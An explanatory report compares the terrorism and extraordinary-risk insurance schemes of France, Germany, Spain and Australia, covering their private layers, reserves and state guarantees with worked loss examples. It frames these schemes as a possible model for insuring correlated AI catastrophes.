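# State-backed terrorism and extraordinary-risk insurance in France, Germany, Spain and Australia, and its use as a model for AI catastrophes

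## Why these schemes exist and what kind of body each one is

France, Germany, Spain and Australia each have a body that keeps terrorism insurance available, and each state has promised to back its body if losses grow too large. These bodies are GAREAT in France, Extremus in Germany, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros (the Consorcio) in Spain, and the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) in Australia. GAREAT, Extremus and ARPC were all set up in the two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when private insurers in much of the world stopped covering terrorism. The Consorcio is about half a century older and also covers floods, earthquakes and other extraordinary events.

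### How insurance spreads a loss

An insurer collects a small, certain payment from many people and uses it to pay the large, uncertain losses of a few. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouses around one port, each worth €1 million and each with a 1-in-100 chance of burning down in a given year. It should expect ten fires a year, costing €10 million in total, so it has to charge each owner €10,000 a year, plus something for expenses and profit. It doesn't need to know which warehouses will burn. As long as the fires are independent of each other, the yearly total will usually be close to ten, and will exceed twenty less than once in 500 years on average.

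Having more policies also makes an insurer's losses more predictable. The typical swing in losses, relative to the expected total, shrinks with the square root of the number of policies. It is about 30 percent either way with 1,000 warehouses and about 3 percent with 100,000.

Some losses are still too big for one company, and for those an insurer buys reinsurance, which is "insurance for insurers" in the plain words of ARPC's *Consumers* page. The insurer cedes, or passes on, part of the risk along with part of the premium. Suppose the port insurer agrees to pay the first €20 million of any one event itself. That is its retention. A reinsurer pays the next band of loss, from €20 million to €100 million, and such a band is called a layer. The reinsurer can buy reinsurance of its own, called retrocession, and here it passes on everything above €60 million. Past €100 million the private money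 runs out. If there is a state guarantee, meaning a government's advance promise to pay or to fund the scheme once losses pass a set point, this is where it starts. Say that it runs up to €500 million. Events of different sizes then fall as follows, in millions of euros:

| Loss from one event | Insurer | Reinsurer | Retrocession | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
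| 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The warehouse owners claim only from their insurer, which collects from the parties above it. If one of those parties is missing, the insurer still owes its customers the whole amount.

### Why terrorism is hard to insure

The bottom row of the table shows what a terrorist attack might do. A bomb in a fuel depot by the docks destroys 300 warehouses in an afternoon, and the claims equal thirty years of fire premiums. Insurers call such losses correlated because one cause strikes many policyholders together. Insuring more warehouses around the same port only increases the loss the insurer could face in a single day.

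An insurer could in principle save up for such an attack if it knew how often to expect one. If an attack comes once in 300 years, it costs €1 million a year on average, or €1,000 per warehouse. If it comes once in 30 years, the fair price is €10,000 per warehouse, as much as the fire cover itself. Attacks on this scale are too rare for anyone to have the records to tell which figure is right. Old records would be a poor guide anyway. Jörg Stapf, the chief executive of Extremus, says in an interview in *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a survey of terrorism schemes by the insurance broker WTW, that trend analysis helps only to a limited extent. He calls the probabilities "inherently unstable" because they change with international relations.

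Unlike storms, terrorists choose their targets, and they may pick the most valuable building in town. The owners who most want cover are therefore the ones insurers are most nervous about. Insurance Journal reported that the worry in Germany's negotiations was about places like skyscrapers and power plants. Precautions are also harder to reward than they are with fire, because barriers around one tower may only send the attacker to the tower next door, whereas a sprinkler system lowers the total damage a fire can do.

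### The withdrawal of cover after 2001

Insurance contracts normally covered terrorism until September 2001, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The September 11 attacks then cost insurers about $40 billion, the largest insured loss in history at that point. That estimate came from Mr Warshawsky, a US Treasury official, whose testimony appears in PropertyCasualty360's *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented* (2002). He added that the stock market had fallen at the same time, reducing the value of insurers' investments, and that an insurance company might fail. Insurers and reinsurers said they no longer knew what to charge for terrorism cover.

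Reinsurers were the first to withdraw terrorism cover. Warren Heck, the chairman of Greater New York Mutual Insurance Company, told a hearing of American insurance regulators that reinsurers' agreements excluded terrorism from 1 January 2002 (PropertyCasualty360, *Coverage Crisis Looms, Insurers Warn*, 2002). Reinsurance prices also rose steeply, so insurers paid more for less cover. In the port example, losing the reinsurer and the retrocession before a state guarantee was in place would raise the insurer's share of the €300 million loss from €20 million to the full amount.

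Insurers were in turn withdrawing terrorism cover from their own customers. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) explained to Congress that February that they were leaving the market because they believed nobody could estimate how often future losses would occur or how large they would be. It also noted that most US states had by then adopted standard wording that excluded terrorism from commercial policies. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing read out GAO's summary, which said that risk had shifted "from reinsurers to primary insurers and then to the insured". Large companies, and businesses of any size near a likely target, were unlikely to find meaningful cover at a price they could afford. The risk was as large as before, but it now lay with individual building owners, who are the least able to spread it.

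Reinsurers also withdrew terrorism cover outside the United States. As the Australian government's scheme took shape, Treasurer Peter Costello said insurers and reinsurers were progressively withdrawing cover and called this an area of "clear market failure" (Costello 2003, *Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation*). German insurers stopped offering cover too because they could not replace the missing reinsurance. In France, reinsurers generally dropped terrorism from their contracts after the New York attacks and an explosion ten days later at the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse. But French law had barred insurers from excluding terrorism from property policies since 1986, so they had to carry the whole risk themselves or stop insuring property.

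After a terrorist attack, a government can borrow immediately and recover the money from taxpayers or policyholders over decades, while an insurer that cannot pay its claims that year goes bankrupt. This is the basic argument for a state guarantee, and it holds even though governments are no better than insurers at guessing how often terrorists will strike. Austria gives some idea of what happens without a guarantee. Its insurers set up a terrorism pool in the autumn of 2002, and the government declined to back it. According to WTW's figures for 2026, the Austrian pool pays at most €200 million a year across all policies, against €8.51 billion for Germany's Extremus. Germany's economy is only about nine times as large as Austria's, so market size cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in what customers want may explain some of the rest, since Extremus covers large industrial risks and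 the Austrian pool also covers private homes.

### What each body is

French insurers had the least time to set up their scheme. Work on GAREAT began a month after the attacks, according to the introduction to Fundación MAPFRE's interview with François Vilnet, GAREAT's vice-president, and the new body opened on 1 January 2002. GAREAT's *historical background* lists its founders as insurance companies, their two trade associations, international reinsurers and the French state. *French GAREAT insurance pool*, a guide by the broker Satec, calls it a co-reinsurance pool, in which each insurer contributes its terrorism risks and takes on a share of everyone's. Legally, GAREAT is an economic interest grouping, a French form for firms that want to run something jointly without making a profit from it. It has members instead of shareholders. One section covers properties insured for €20 million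 or more and the other covers everything smaller, and members are jointly liable for the losses of the section they belong to.

GAREAT describes itself, fairly, as neither an insurer nor a reinsurer. It arranges reinsurance for its members and returns any unspent premium at the end of each year. The state does not own it but has representatives in its governing bodies, alongside the members, some reinsurers and the members' trade association, France Assureurs. The state backs the pool through a separate company, Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), which has been the French state's reinsurer since 1946. Policyholders deal only with their ordinary insurer, which issues the policy, pays claims and then recovers what it can from the pool. The pool covers only property damage and the resulting loss of income. A separate public fund, financed by a charge on property policies, compensates people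 injured in an attack.

Unlike the other schemes, Extremus is simply an insurance company. German insurers and reinsurers founded it in September 2002, with headquarters in Cologne. Insurance Journal counts sixteen founders and WTW seventeen. They own the company, and some also sell it reinsurance. Insurance Post reported at the launch that the shareholders, including AIG, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, were already warning of circumstances in which they would shut it down. Extremus had to find customers like any other company, and by 2006 it insured 1,109 businesses, according to DW.

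Those customers are large because Extremus has always insured only property above a high minimum value. Extremus issues the terrorism policy itself, so a German manufacturer can insure against fire with its usual insurer and against terrorism with Extremus, and after a bombing it makes the terrorism claim directly to Extremus. The federal government owns no part of the company, but it provides the guarantee, and the Federal Ministry of Finance must approve any change to the arrangement. In 2022 the ministry began reviewing whether to keep this structure. It considered a state-owned reinsurer, compulsory terrorism insurance, and having no insurer and letting the state compensate victims after an attack. Stapf told WTW that the ministry decided to stay with Extremus.

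Australia chose a state-owned reinsurer, ARPC. Costello announced the plan in October 2002, Parliament passed the Terrorism Insurance Act in 2003, and ARPC began operating on 1 July that year. The government put in A$5 million to cover the months before the first premiums arrived, and Costello expected to recover it within the same financial year. The Australian government owns ARPC, which sits within the Treasury's portfolio, and a minister appoints its board, according to ARPC's *About us* page. Since July 2022 ARPC has also run a pool for cyclones and the floods they cause.

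The Australian scheme is unusual because the Act can override terrorism exclusions in commercial property policies written by private insurers. Once a minister formally declares that a terrorist incident has taken place, the exclusion has no effect and the insurer has to pay. ARPC exists so that insurers can reinsure this liability. It does not deal with ordinary policyholders. The private insurer issues the policy and handles the claim, then recovers part of the cost from ARPC if it has bought reinsurance there. ARPC's own task is fairly small because it deals only with insurers, of which there were 231 in June 2025, and they have their own claims departments.

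Spain's Consorcio has existed since December 1954, when a law merged several older funds, the earliest of them from 1944 (Soriano Clavero, 2023, *Legislative story to the extraordinary risk covers*). It covered political violence and public disorder from the start, along with floods and earthquakes. So when reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after the 2001 attacks, Spain already had a permanent institution that did. France modelled its scheme on the Consorcio and Pool Re, which British insurers and the Treasury had set up in 1993 after an IRA bombing in the City of London.

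The Consorcio belongs to the state. Its statute, BOE's *Real Decreto Legislativo 7/2004, de 29 de octubre* (2004), makes it a public business entity attached to Spain's economy ministry, with its own legal personality and assets separate from the state's. It insures people and firms directly, but through policies that private insurers sell. When a Spanish household buys home insurance, the private insurer covers fire and theft. A compulsory clause in the policy makes the Consorcio cover extraordinary risks, unless the private insurer has expressly taken those on. WTW describes the result as two insurance contracts in one policy. The private insurer collects a surcharge for the Consorcio along with its own premium and passes the surcharge on every month. After a bombing or a flood, the household claims from the Consorcio, which pays it directly.

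AI catastrophes are losses from AI systems that are too large or too correlated for private insurers to carry alone. People who design insurance for them look at these schemes because the problem is similar. One flaw in a widely used AI system could hurt thousands of firms on the same day, and there is no long record of such losses to base a price on. WTW's interview with Stapf includes the narrower suggestion that cyber threats and pandemics may also need partnerships between the state and private insurers.

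## Private money and reserves beneath the state

Each of the four states pays for an attack only after other money runs out. A scheme can save that money from premiums in quiet years, or it can pay reinsurers and investors to commit theirs. Spain relies on savings, France and Germany rely on outside commitments, and Australia uses some of each. The table shows what each scheme has available before the state starts paying. The European figures come from WTW's survey for 2026.

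| Scheme | First to pay | Hired from reinsurers and investors | Next to pay | Total before the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAREAT, large risks | Members, €500m | €2.3bn | – | €2.8bn |
| GAREAT, small and medium risks | Members, €50m | €600m | Members, €179m | €829m |
| Extremus | Extremus, €30m | €2.5bn | – | €2.53bn |
| ARPC | Insurers, up to A$200m, then ARPC, A$500m | A$2bn | ARPC, about A$1bn | Up to about A$3.7bn |
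| The Consorcio | The Consorcio's reserve, about €10bn | None | – | About €10bn |

The Australian row combines the reinsurance that ARPC bought for 2026 with its assets at June 2025. The Spanish figure is an estimate based on what the Valencia floods cost.

### Hired capital in France and Germany

The members of GAREAT's large-risks section pay the first €500 million of losses between them. If an attack caused €500 million of losses, an insurer with a one-tenth share of the section would pay €50 million, even if it insured none of the wrecked buildings.

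GAREAT has built up no reserves of its own in more than twenty mostly quiet years. It spends less than half of the premium it collects on reinsurance, including what it pays to CCR, and returns to its members whatever is left after claims and running costs. Members may have kept that money or paid it out to their shareholders. Insurers, reinsurers and CCR each decide whether to set money aside for future attacks. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against losses they have agreed to bear, so capital does back the €500 million, but the same capital also backs each company's cover for storms, fires and car crashes.

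In the section for smaller properties, members bear the first €50 million of losses, reinsurers bear the next €600 million, and members bear up to another €179 million above that. Members would therefore pay €50 million of a €400 million loss and €200 million of an €800 million loss. They in effect reinsure themselves for the top band, which an attack is least likely to reach.

Extremus carries the first €30 million of losses itself, and reinsurers carry the next €2.5 billion, about 99 percent of the private money. Extremus would struggle to cover that much on its own. Stapf told WTW that the founders had expected premium income of €500 million or more, but the company took in just over €100 million in 2003, still its best year. Even if it earned that much every year with no claims or expenses, it would need about 25 years to save €2.5 billion.

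Extremus buys reinsurance from its shareholders, other companies active in the German market, and international reinsurers. German life, health and accident policies don't exclude terrorism, so a large German insurance group could lose money from the same attack on its own policies, as a part-owner of Extremus, and as its reinsurer. The €2.5 billion is therefore less independent of the rest of the German market than it looks, though the international reinsurers reduce this dependence.

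### The Athéna I catastrophe bond

Since January 2025, investors rather than reinsurers have provided a small part of GAREAT's cover through a catastrophe bond called Athéna I. A catastrophe bond is roughly a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if a particular disaster happens. The details of the bond come from Artemis' *French terror pool GAREAT sponsoring €100m Athéna I Re catastrophe bond*, a news report written as it was going on sale.

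A company set up in Ireland to issue the bond holds the investors' money in safe assets. Investors receive the earnings on those assets plus a premium that GAREAT pays the company. If GAREAT's losses in a year stay below €500 million, the investors lose nothing. Between €500 million and €700 million, the €100 million bond covers half of the losses and ordinary reinsurers cover the other half. A €600 million loss would therefore cost the investors €50 million, and a €700 million loss would cost them all €100 million.

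The bond pays according to GAREAT's actual losses, added up over the year, so two attacks costing it €300 million each would count as €600 million. Some catastrophe bonds pay according to a measurement, such as the strength of an earthquake, and can pay too little if the measurement doesn't match the damage well. GAREAT avoids that risk, but it has to work out its losses before it can collect.

Modellers for the sale estimated that investors had a 1.14 percent chance of losing anything in a given year, or about 1 in 88, and that their average loss would be 0.98 percent of their money a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an expected loss of about 86 percent in any year when the bond pays out. The modellers therefore thought that an attack big enough to reach €500 million would usually go well past it. There have been so few attacks of this size that the precision of these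 estimates deserves little confidence.

The sellers were offering investors between 4.75 and 5.5 percent a year for taking this risk. On €100 million, GAREAT would pay around €5 million a year for cover with a modelled average payout of just under €1 million a year. All reinsurance of rare disasters costs more than its average payout, because whoever provides it has to tie up a lot of money for a long time and might lose nearly all of it in a day.

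The bond gives GAREAT some advantages over an ordinary reinsurance contract. Investors have already handed over the cash, so GAREAT needn't worry about whether they can pay after a disaster. The cover also runs for three annual periods, so an attack in London or New York in the meantime would not lead to a higher price or a cancelled contract the following January. *French terror risk pool GAREAT diversifies sources of reinsurance* (Gallin, 2024) reported that GAREAT also wanted to draw on a wider range of capital. Having other sources helps if reinsurers all withdraw together, as they did after 2001.

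The bond provides only about 4 percent of the reinsurance GAREAT buys, and it would be hard to raise much more this way. Athéna I was only the third terrorism catastrophe bond, after two for Britain's Pool Re. Artemis noted that many catastrophe bond funds can't hold it because they invest only in natural-disaster risk. The market has grown a little since. *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk* (Evans, July 2026) describes a bond that gives the insurer AXA XL US$67.5 million of protection. That is a small fraction of the €2.2 billion that GAREAT gets from ordinary reinsurers.

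### Australia's mixture

Australian insurers that reinsure with ARPC pay the first part of their terrorism losses themselves. According to *Cyclone reinsurance pool* (2025), an Australian Treasury consultation paper that covers both of ARPC's pools, an insurer's retention for the year is 5 percent of the premiums it collects for fire and industrial property cover, with a minimum of A$100,000 and a maximum of A$12.5 million. An insurer that collects A$40 million therefore pays the first A$2 million of its losses. One that collects A$400 million pays the first A$12.5 million, because 5 percent of its premiums would be A$20 million, which is above the maximum.

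Together, insurers also retain at most A$200 million per incident. If their retentions added up to A$250 million, each insurer's retention would fall by a fifth.

ARPC pays next. At June 2025, it would have paid the first A$350 million, its "deductible", from its own assets. Its retrocession reinsurers would have covered the next A$2.15 billion. ARPC would then have used its remaining A$1.16 billion before drawing on the state guarantee. Because the reinsurers pay before ARPC uses this remaining money, ARPC would have kept all of it unless the losses reaching ARPC exceeded A$2.5 billion.

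For 2026, ARPC raised the deductible from A$350 million to A$500 million and cut the retrocession from A$2.15 billion to A$2 billion. The programme still ends at A$2.5 billion, but ARPC now bears the losses between A$350 million and A$500 million itself. The next table shows the effect in millions of Australian dollars. It leaves out the insurers' retentions and assumes that ARPC has A$1.51 billion of its own in both years, the figure for June 2025 in *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* (2026), a summary of ARPC's finances and cyclone cover.

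| Loss reaching ARPC | 2025: ARPC | 2025: reinsurers | 2025: state | 2026: ARPC | 2026: reinsurers | 2026: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 350 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 650 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 350 | 2,150 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 1,450 | 2,150 | 0 | 1,510 | 2,000 | 90 |

ARPC now pays an extra A$150 million from its savings for any attack that costs it A$500 million or more, unless the savings run out first. The state also starts paying earlier, at about A$3.51 billion instead of A$3.66 billion. Neither change is large for a scheme with a total capacity of about A$14 billion, including the guarantee. In return, ARPC no longer pays for the band of reinsurance that was most likely to be claimed on, which is normally the most expensive part of a programme per dollar of cover.

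The previous renewal had made a bigger cut. According to the Treasury's paper, ARPC paid A$65.6 million a year in 2022–23 and 2023–24 for A$3.5 billion of cover above a deductible of A$225 million. For 2025 it paid A$53.6 million for A$2.15 billion above A$350 million. The premium fell by 18 percent and the cover by 39 percent, so each dollar of cover became about a third more expensive. The average price would have risen even if reinsurers had not raised their prices, because most of the cover that ARPC gave up was between A$2.5 billion and A$3.7 billion, where cover is cheapest because losses are least likely to reach that level.

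ARPC (2026) attributed the latest change to its view of the risk, the state of the reinsurance market and the protection it already gets from the guarantee. Insurance Business' *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause* (2026) observed that ARPC had not bought more protection in response to two declared terrorist incidents in quick succession. But ARPC (2026) dates the decision to change the programme to mid-2025, before the first of these incidents, the Bondi Beach attack of 14 December 2025. ARPC could perhaps have reversed the decision when it finished negotiating in December, but it did not cut its cover in response to the attacks.

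It isn't clear that ARPC should buy retrocession. ARPC began buying it at the end of 2008, after a 2006 government review sought to bring private companies back into terrorism cover. The Treasury doubts that this has worked, because private companies still can't replace ARPC and say they would prefer it to continue. The guarantee lets ARPC pay claims up to the guarantee's limit even without reinsurers, so it could save the premium instead.

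Saving the premium would be slow, though. At A$53.6 million a year, and ignoring investment returns, ARPC would need 40 years to put aside the A$2.15 billion that its reinsurers promised for 2025. Saving works out better on average if attacks that use up the whole layer come less than once in 40 years, but buying the cover works out much better if one comes in the next ten. Without retrocession, any loss above A$1.5 billion would exhaust the terrorism pool's assets and trigger the government guarantee. The case for retrocession therefore depends largely on how much the government minds being called on early.

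The Treasury's other argument against retrocession is that the cyclone pool gives ARPC extra reserves. This argument was weak when the Treasury made it, because Cyclone Alfred had left the cyclone pool with a deficit of A$734 million at June 2025. ARPC as a whole therefore had net assets of only about A$772 million, roughly half what the terrorism pool had by itself.

### Spain's reserve

The Consorcio buys no reinsurance and has no plans to, although the law allows it. It pays claims from an equalisation reserve, which is money saved in years with few losses to cover years with large ones. WTW reports that the Valencia floods of October 2024 cost it nearly €5 billion, the biggest loss in its history and about a third of the reserve. That implies the reserve fell from roughly €15 billion to roughly €10 billion.

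Even the smaller figure is more than three times what GAREAT's members, reinsurers and investors would together pay for an attack on large properties. But the comparison somewhat overstates Spain's advantage, because GAREAT's money is for terrorism alone, while the Consorcio's reserve also has to cover floods, earthquakes and storms. Losses from those disasters can leave less for a terrorist attack. The Consorcio has also been collecting surcharges since the 1950s, and a country starting today would need decades to build a similar reserve.

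### What saving and hiring cost

A scheme's reserves earn investment income. ARPC (2025) reported A$120 million of investment income across its two pools for the year to June 2025, about twice the A$59.6 million it spent on retrocession. A scheme that buys private cover such as retrocession pays for it every year and, if there is no attack, gets only that year's protection for the money.

Holding a reserve also costs money. The Australian government charges ARPC A$35 million a year to keep its capital, reasoning that the money belongs to the public and could be used elsewhere. The amount dates from a 2015 review, which compared it with what private reinsurers might charge to cover the first losses. The consultants Pottinger estimated A$30 million to A$70 million a year for the first A$360 million of losses, and the government's actuary reached A$35 million by a separate calculation. By that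 measure, a reserve isn't much cheaper than reinsurance in the lower layers.

The biggest drawback of relying on reserves is that a disaster may come before they have built up. The cyclone pool opened in July 2022, and the last insurers required to join it did so by the end of 2024. Cyclone Alfred arrived about three months later and caused around A$1.6 billion of claims, against annual premiums of A$651 million. The pool did not have to call on its guarantee because claims take time to settle and premiums kept coming in. A private insurer whose liabilities exceeded its assets would have been in serious trouble with its regulator. The pool can run a deficit for a while and recover because insurers must keep paying into it.

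### How quickly the money arrives

A reserve should be the quickest source of cash, provided the scheme has kept enough of it in assets it can sell easily. ARPC says it models this. Reinsurance takes more work to collect because the scheme has to document its losses and then claim from each reinsurer. ARPC's 45 reinsurers in 2025 all had credit ratings of A- or better, which makes a default unlikely. The main risk is an attack large enough to hurt many reinsurers and the stock market together, as September 11 did. Athéna I avoids the credit risk because the cash is already in place, though GAREAT still has to establish its losses.

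Slow payment by reinsurers may matter less than it seems to the owner of a bombed factory in France or Australia, because the ordinary insurer owes the claim whether or not the pool has collected from its reinsurers. Extremus is more exposed to such delays because it pays its customers itself and retains only the first €30 million of losses, with €2.5 billion of reinsurance above that.

### After a large loss

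Buying reinsurance and building reserves differ most in the year after a disaster. Reinsurance leaves the scheme's reserves intact, but the scheme has to buy it again, and reinsurers that have just lost €2.5 billion will charge much more or refuse altogether, as they did after 2001. An attack could therefore leave GAREAT or Extremus needing as much cover as before, with far less private money to pay claims before the state does.

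Longer contracts delay this problem. ARPC's current retrocession runs for up to three years, and ARPC can cancel and replace it early. But a scheme attacked in the last year of its contract gets little benefit from the delay. Reinsurance may also run short within a single year. Extremus's limits apply to the year's total losses, so if an attack in March used up the reinsurance, only the state's layer would be left until December.

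Spain's scheme was in a much stronger position after its record loss. The Consorcio didn't change its surcharge rates after the Valencia flood. Spanish insurers' premiums grew by nearly 14 percent in 2025, and WTW expects the Consorcio's surcharge income to have grown by a similar amount. The Consorcio doesn't depend on reinsurers to stay in business, and by the rough figures above, it could pay for one more flood of the same size, and probably two, before it needed the state.

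A reserve can still be too small. After riots in South Africa in July 2021, SASRIA, the country's public insurer for riots and terrorism, paid out 32 billion rand, and the state, its shareholder, had to put in 22 billion rand to restore its capital.

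## The state guarantee: its limit, its price and its duration

France sets no limit on what the state will pay once a terrorism loss uses up the private money and reserves. Germany's limit is €5.98 billion a year, and Australia's is A$10 billion. Spain's government guarantees whatever the Consorcio can't pay from its own funds. None of the four governments has had to pay so far.

| | France | Germany | Australia | Spain |
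|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pays above | €2.8bn | €2.53bn a year | About A$3.7bn | The Consorcio's reserve, about €7.1bn |
| Most the state pays | No limit | €5.98bn a year | A$10bn | Whatever the Consorcio can't pay |
| End date | None | End of 2029 | None, but a review every five years | None |

### What each state has promised

The French guarantee rests on one sentence of the Insurance Code, which authorises CCR to reinsure terrorism "with the guarantee of the State", in the translation published as French Business Law's *Article L431-10 of the French Insurance Code*. The sentence sets no ceiling or end date. CCR, which the state wholly owns, uses this authority to reinsure GAREAT's large-risks section for all losses above €2.8 billion. Under French Business Law's *Article A431-6 of the French Insurance Code*, a separate agreement between the minister for the economy and CCR sets out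 when and how CCR can call on the state. CCR must also keep a separate account and a special reserve for terrorism, so some of its own money may be used before the taxpayer's.

The French guarantee has no upper limit, but it excludes some business and some territories. WTW notes that GAREAT's large-risks section accepts some business beyond the terrorism cover that French law requires, and CCR's unlimited cover excludes that business. CCR's cover also excludes losses in New Caledonia and French Polynesia. For smaller properties, the state has given its guarantee to insurers individually, according to a technical note from the French risk managers' association, AMRAE (2019).

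The threshold above which the French state pays has also risen. Insurers and the French Treasury set it at €2 billion for large risks from January 2010, according to AMRAE, and it is now €2.8 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. France can therefore reduce the state's exposure while keeping its guarantee unlimited, by having the private market cover more of the losses before the state pays.

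Germany's guarantee is a layer of reinsurance above the private ones. The state would pay up to €5.98 billion for a year's losses, which brings Extremus's total capacity to €8.51 billion. Extremus limits what it pays any one client to €1.5 billion, so no single car maker or chemical company can use up the guarantee. The Federal Ministry of Finance decides whether to renew the guarantee and for how long.

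The French and German guarantees are both forms of reinsurance, so the state pays claims and doesn't get the money back. Denmark's scheme for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological terrorism is much closer to a loan. The state would pay first, up to 15.9 billion kroner at the 2022 level, and policyholders would repay it through a 5 percent charge on their premiums, WTW reports.

Australia's guarantee is in section 35 of the *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003*, in the version the Federal Register of Legislation published in 2022. The federal government guarantees whatever ARPC owes, except what it owes to the government itself. Cyclone claims have a separate guarantee. Parliament has authorised the spending in advance, so the government wouldn't need a new vote after an attack.

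The payment under section 35 isn't a loan either, but the government could still recover it from later premiums, because the minister can order ARPC to pay dividends and other sums to the Commonwealth. The plan Costello originally announced involved more borrowing. A pool of about A$300 million would have been backed first by a A$1 billion bank credit line, underwritten by the Commonwealth, and then by a A$9 billion government indemnity. ARPC would have had to repay the A$1 billion.

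The sources describe Spain's guarantee less precisely than the other three. WTW lists Spain among the countries whose government backs the scheme. The Spanish entry in *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* explains how the Consorcio builds its reserve but gives no ceiling, fee or end date for the state's support. These terms may matter less in Spain because the state owns the Consorcio. A fee would move money from one part of the state to another. A government is also unlikely to let its own insurer fail after a disaster, as South Africa's rescue of SASRIA suggests.

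The same entry gives the Consorcio's reserve as around €7.1 billion in October 2025. That is a better estimate than the roughly €10 billion implied by WTW's account of the Valencia floods, and it means the state guarantee would be needed sooner. The Consorcio could pay for one more flood like Valencia's, which cost €4.96 billion, but the remaining €2 billion or so wouldn't cover a second.

### Germany's short renewals

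For most of its history, Extremus has had a short-term guarantee, which Stapf told WTW typically needed renewing every two to three years. In July 2005, the finance ministry extended the guarantee, which was due to end that December, by two years. The ministry said the London bombings that week had shown how important the programme was, according to Insurance Journal's *Germany Extending State Terrorist Insurance by 2 Years* (2005). Total cover was then $12 billion a year, or about €10 billion, so it has since shrunk even before adjusting for inflation.

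Later decisions came closer to the deadline. Alexander Mahnke, who chaired the GVNW, an association of German companies that buy insurance, told StrategicRisk that the ministry had caused considerable uncertainty by deciding so late in 2019. The next extension came in November 2022, about six weeks before the guarantee was due to expire, and lasted only until the end of 2024 (Business Insurance, *Germany extends state guarantee for terror insurer by two years*, 17 November 2022).

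Renewing the guarantee late causes trouble even if everyone expects the renewal. Companies arrange next year's insurance in the autumn, and a bank that has lent money for a factory may require terrorism cover as a condition of the loan. Mahnke complained that without the scheme, companies couldn't have met such conditions, or not in time. The Federation of German Industries made a similar point in 2022, welcoming the extension but calling it late.

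After its review of alternatives, the ministry gave Extremus a guarantee for five years from 1 January 2025. Companies can now plan several renewals of their insurance knowing that the guarantee will be in place. But five years is short compared with the life of a commercial property loan. If a company borrows for ten years in 2026, its lender's security depends on a government decision due by the end of 2029.

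Because Germany's guarantee is short, the state can withdraw if private insurers become able to take over, or renegotiate the terms if the threat gets worse. Australia keeps the same option with less disruption. Its guarantee continues unless Parliament changes the law, but the minister must review the need for the Act at least every five years. The Australian Treasury's *Review of the Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003* (2025) explains that the government meant the terrorism pool to be temporary, but all six reviews from 2006 to 2021 concluded that it should continue. The Treasury is now asking whether to treat it as permanent.

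### Claims above a limit

Once Extremus has paid out €8.51 billion in claims for a single year, it owes its customers nothing more. No ordinary insurer covers the rest, so the owners of the damaged property have to absorb it or ask the government for help.

Australia handles the problem by cutting claims. When the minister declares a terrorist incident that would otherwise cost the Commonwealth more than A$10 billion, the minister must also set a "reduction percentage", by which insurers reduce the affected claims. If an attack caused A$16 billion of insured losses, the insurers, ARPC and its reinsurers could pay about A$3.71 billion between them and the Commonwealth A$10 billion, leaving about A$2.29 billion uncovered. The minister would need to cut claims by about 14 percent, so a business with a A$10 million claim would get about A$8.6 million.

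The cut applies only to claims that an insurer owes solely because the Act has overridden a terrorism exclusion. For policies made since October 2003, the insurer must also have reinsured that liability, at least in part, with ARPC. An insurer that chose to keep the risk, or whose policy covered terrorism in the first place, has to pay in full. The owners of two neighbouring shops with the same damage could therefore receive different amounts, depending on the wording of their policies and on their insurers' reinsurance decisions, which they probably knew nothing about.

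The minister also has to set the percentage early, when nobody knows the final cost. The minister can lower it later, as often as necessary, but cannot raise it. A cautious minister would therefore start with a large cut and reduce it as the claims come in. Policyholders would then wait for part of their money, possibly for years, but nobody would have to pay anything back.

The law is less clear about what happens if the minister initially cuts claims by too little. The A$10 billion figure appears in the rule for cutting claims, but section 35 has no ceiling, so read literally it would require the Commonwealth to pay any amount above A$10 billion. But the Australian Treasury describes the guarantee as limited to A$10 billion. Section 35 also requires ARPC to warn the minister if it expects to fall short even with the guarantee, which suggests that the drafters thought such a shortfall was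 possible. The government would probably want to settle the point before a very large attack.

The minister's running total towards the A$10 billion limit includes payments for earlier incidents. The Act sets no date on which the count restarts, whereas Germany's limit resets every January. If one attack used A$8 billion of the Australian guarantee, only A$2 billion would be left for the next, even ten years later, unless Parliament changed the law.

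### Two losses worked through

Losses of €4 billion and €12 billion illustrate the differences. The calculation assumes that a single attack causes the whole loss, that the scheme has had no other claims that year, that all the damaged property is insured for its full value, and that every reinsurer pays in full. For France, it also assumes that the whole loss falls in GAREAT's large-risks section and within the compulsory cover, and it counts CCR's payments as the state's. For Germany, it assumes that every owner is a customer of Extremus and that no single claim exceeds €1.5 billion or any of Extremus's lower limits for particular kinds of loss.

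Spain's figures include the €7.1 billion reserve but no other assets. Australia's are based on losses of A$4 billion and A$12 billion, ARPC's reinsurance for 2026, its own assets at June 2025, and the maximum of A$200 million from insurers. Amounts are in billions of the local currency, and an Australian dollar is worth much less than a euro, so the Australian attacks are smaller.

| Country and loss | Insurers and scheme | Reinsurers and investors | State | Unpaid |
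|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, €4bn | 0.50 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| France, €12bn | 0.50 | 2.30 | 9.20 | 0 |
| Germany, €4bn | 0.03 | 2.50 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Germany, €12bn | 0.03 | 2.50 | 5.98 | 3.49 |
| Spain, €4bn | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain, €12bn | 7.10 | 0 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Australia, A$4bn | 1.71 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Australia, A$12bn | 1.71 | 2.00 | 8.29 | 0 |

For the smaller loss, the German state pays slightly more than the French state because Germany's private layers end at a lower amount. For the €12 billion loss, the French state pays €3.22 billion more than the German state, and €3.49 billion of German companies' claims goes unpaid. If Extremus spread this shortfall in proportion to claims, each customer would get about 71 percent of its claim.

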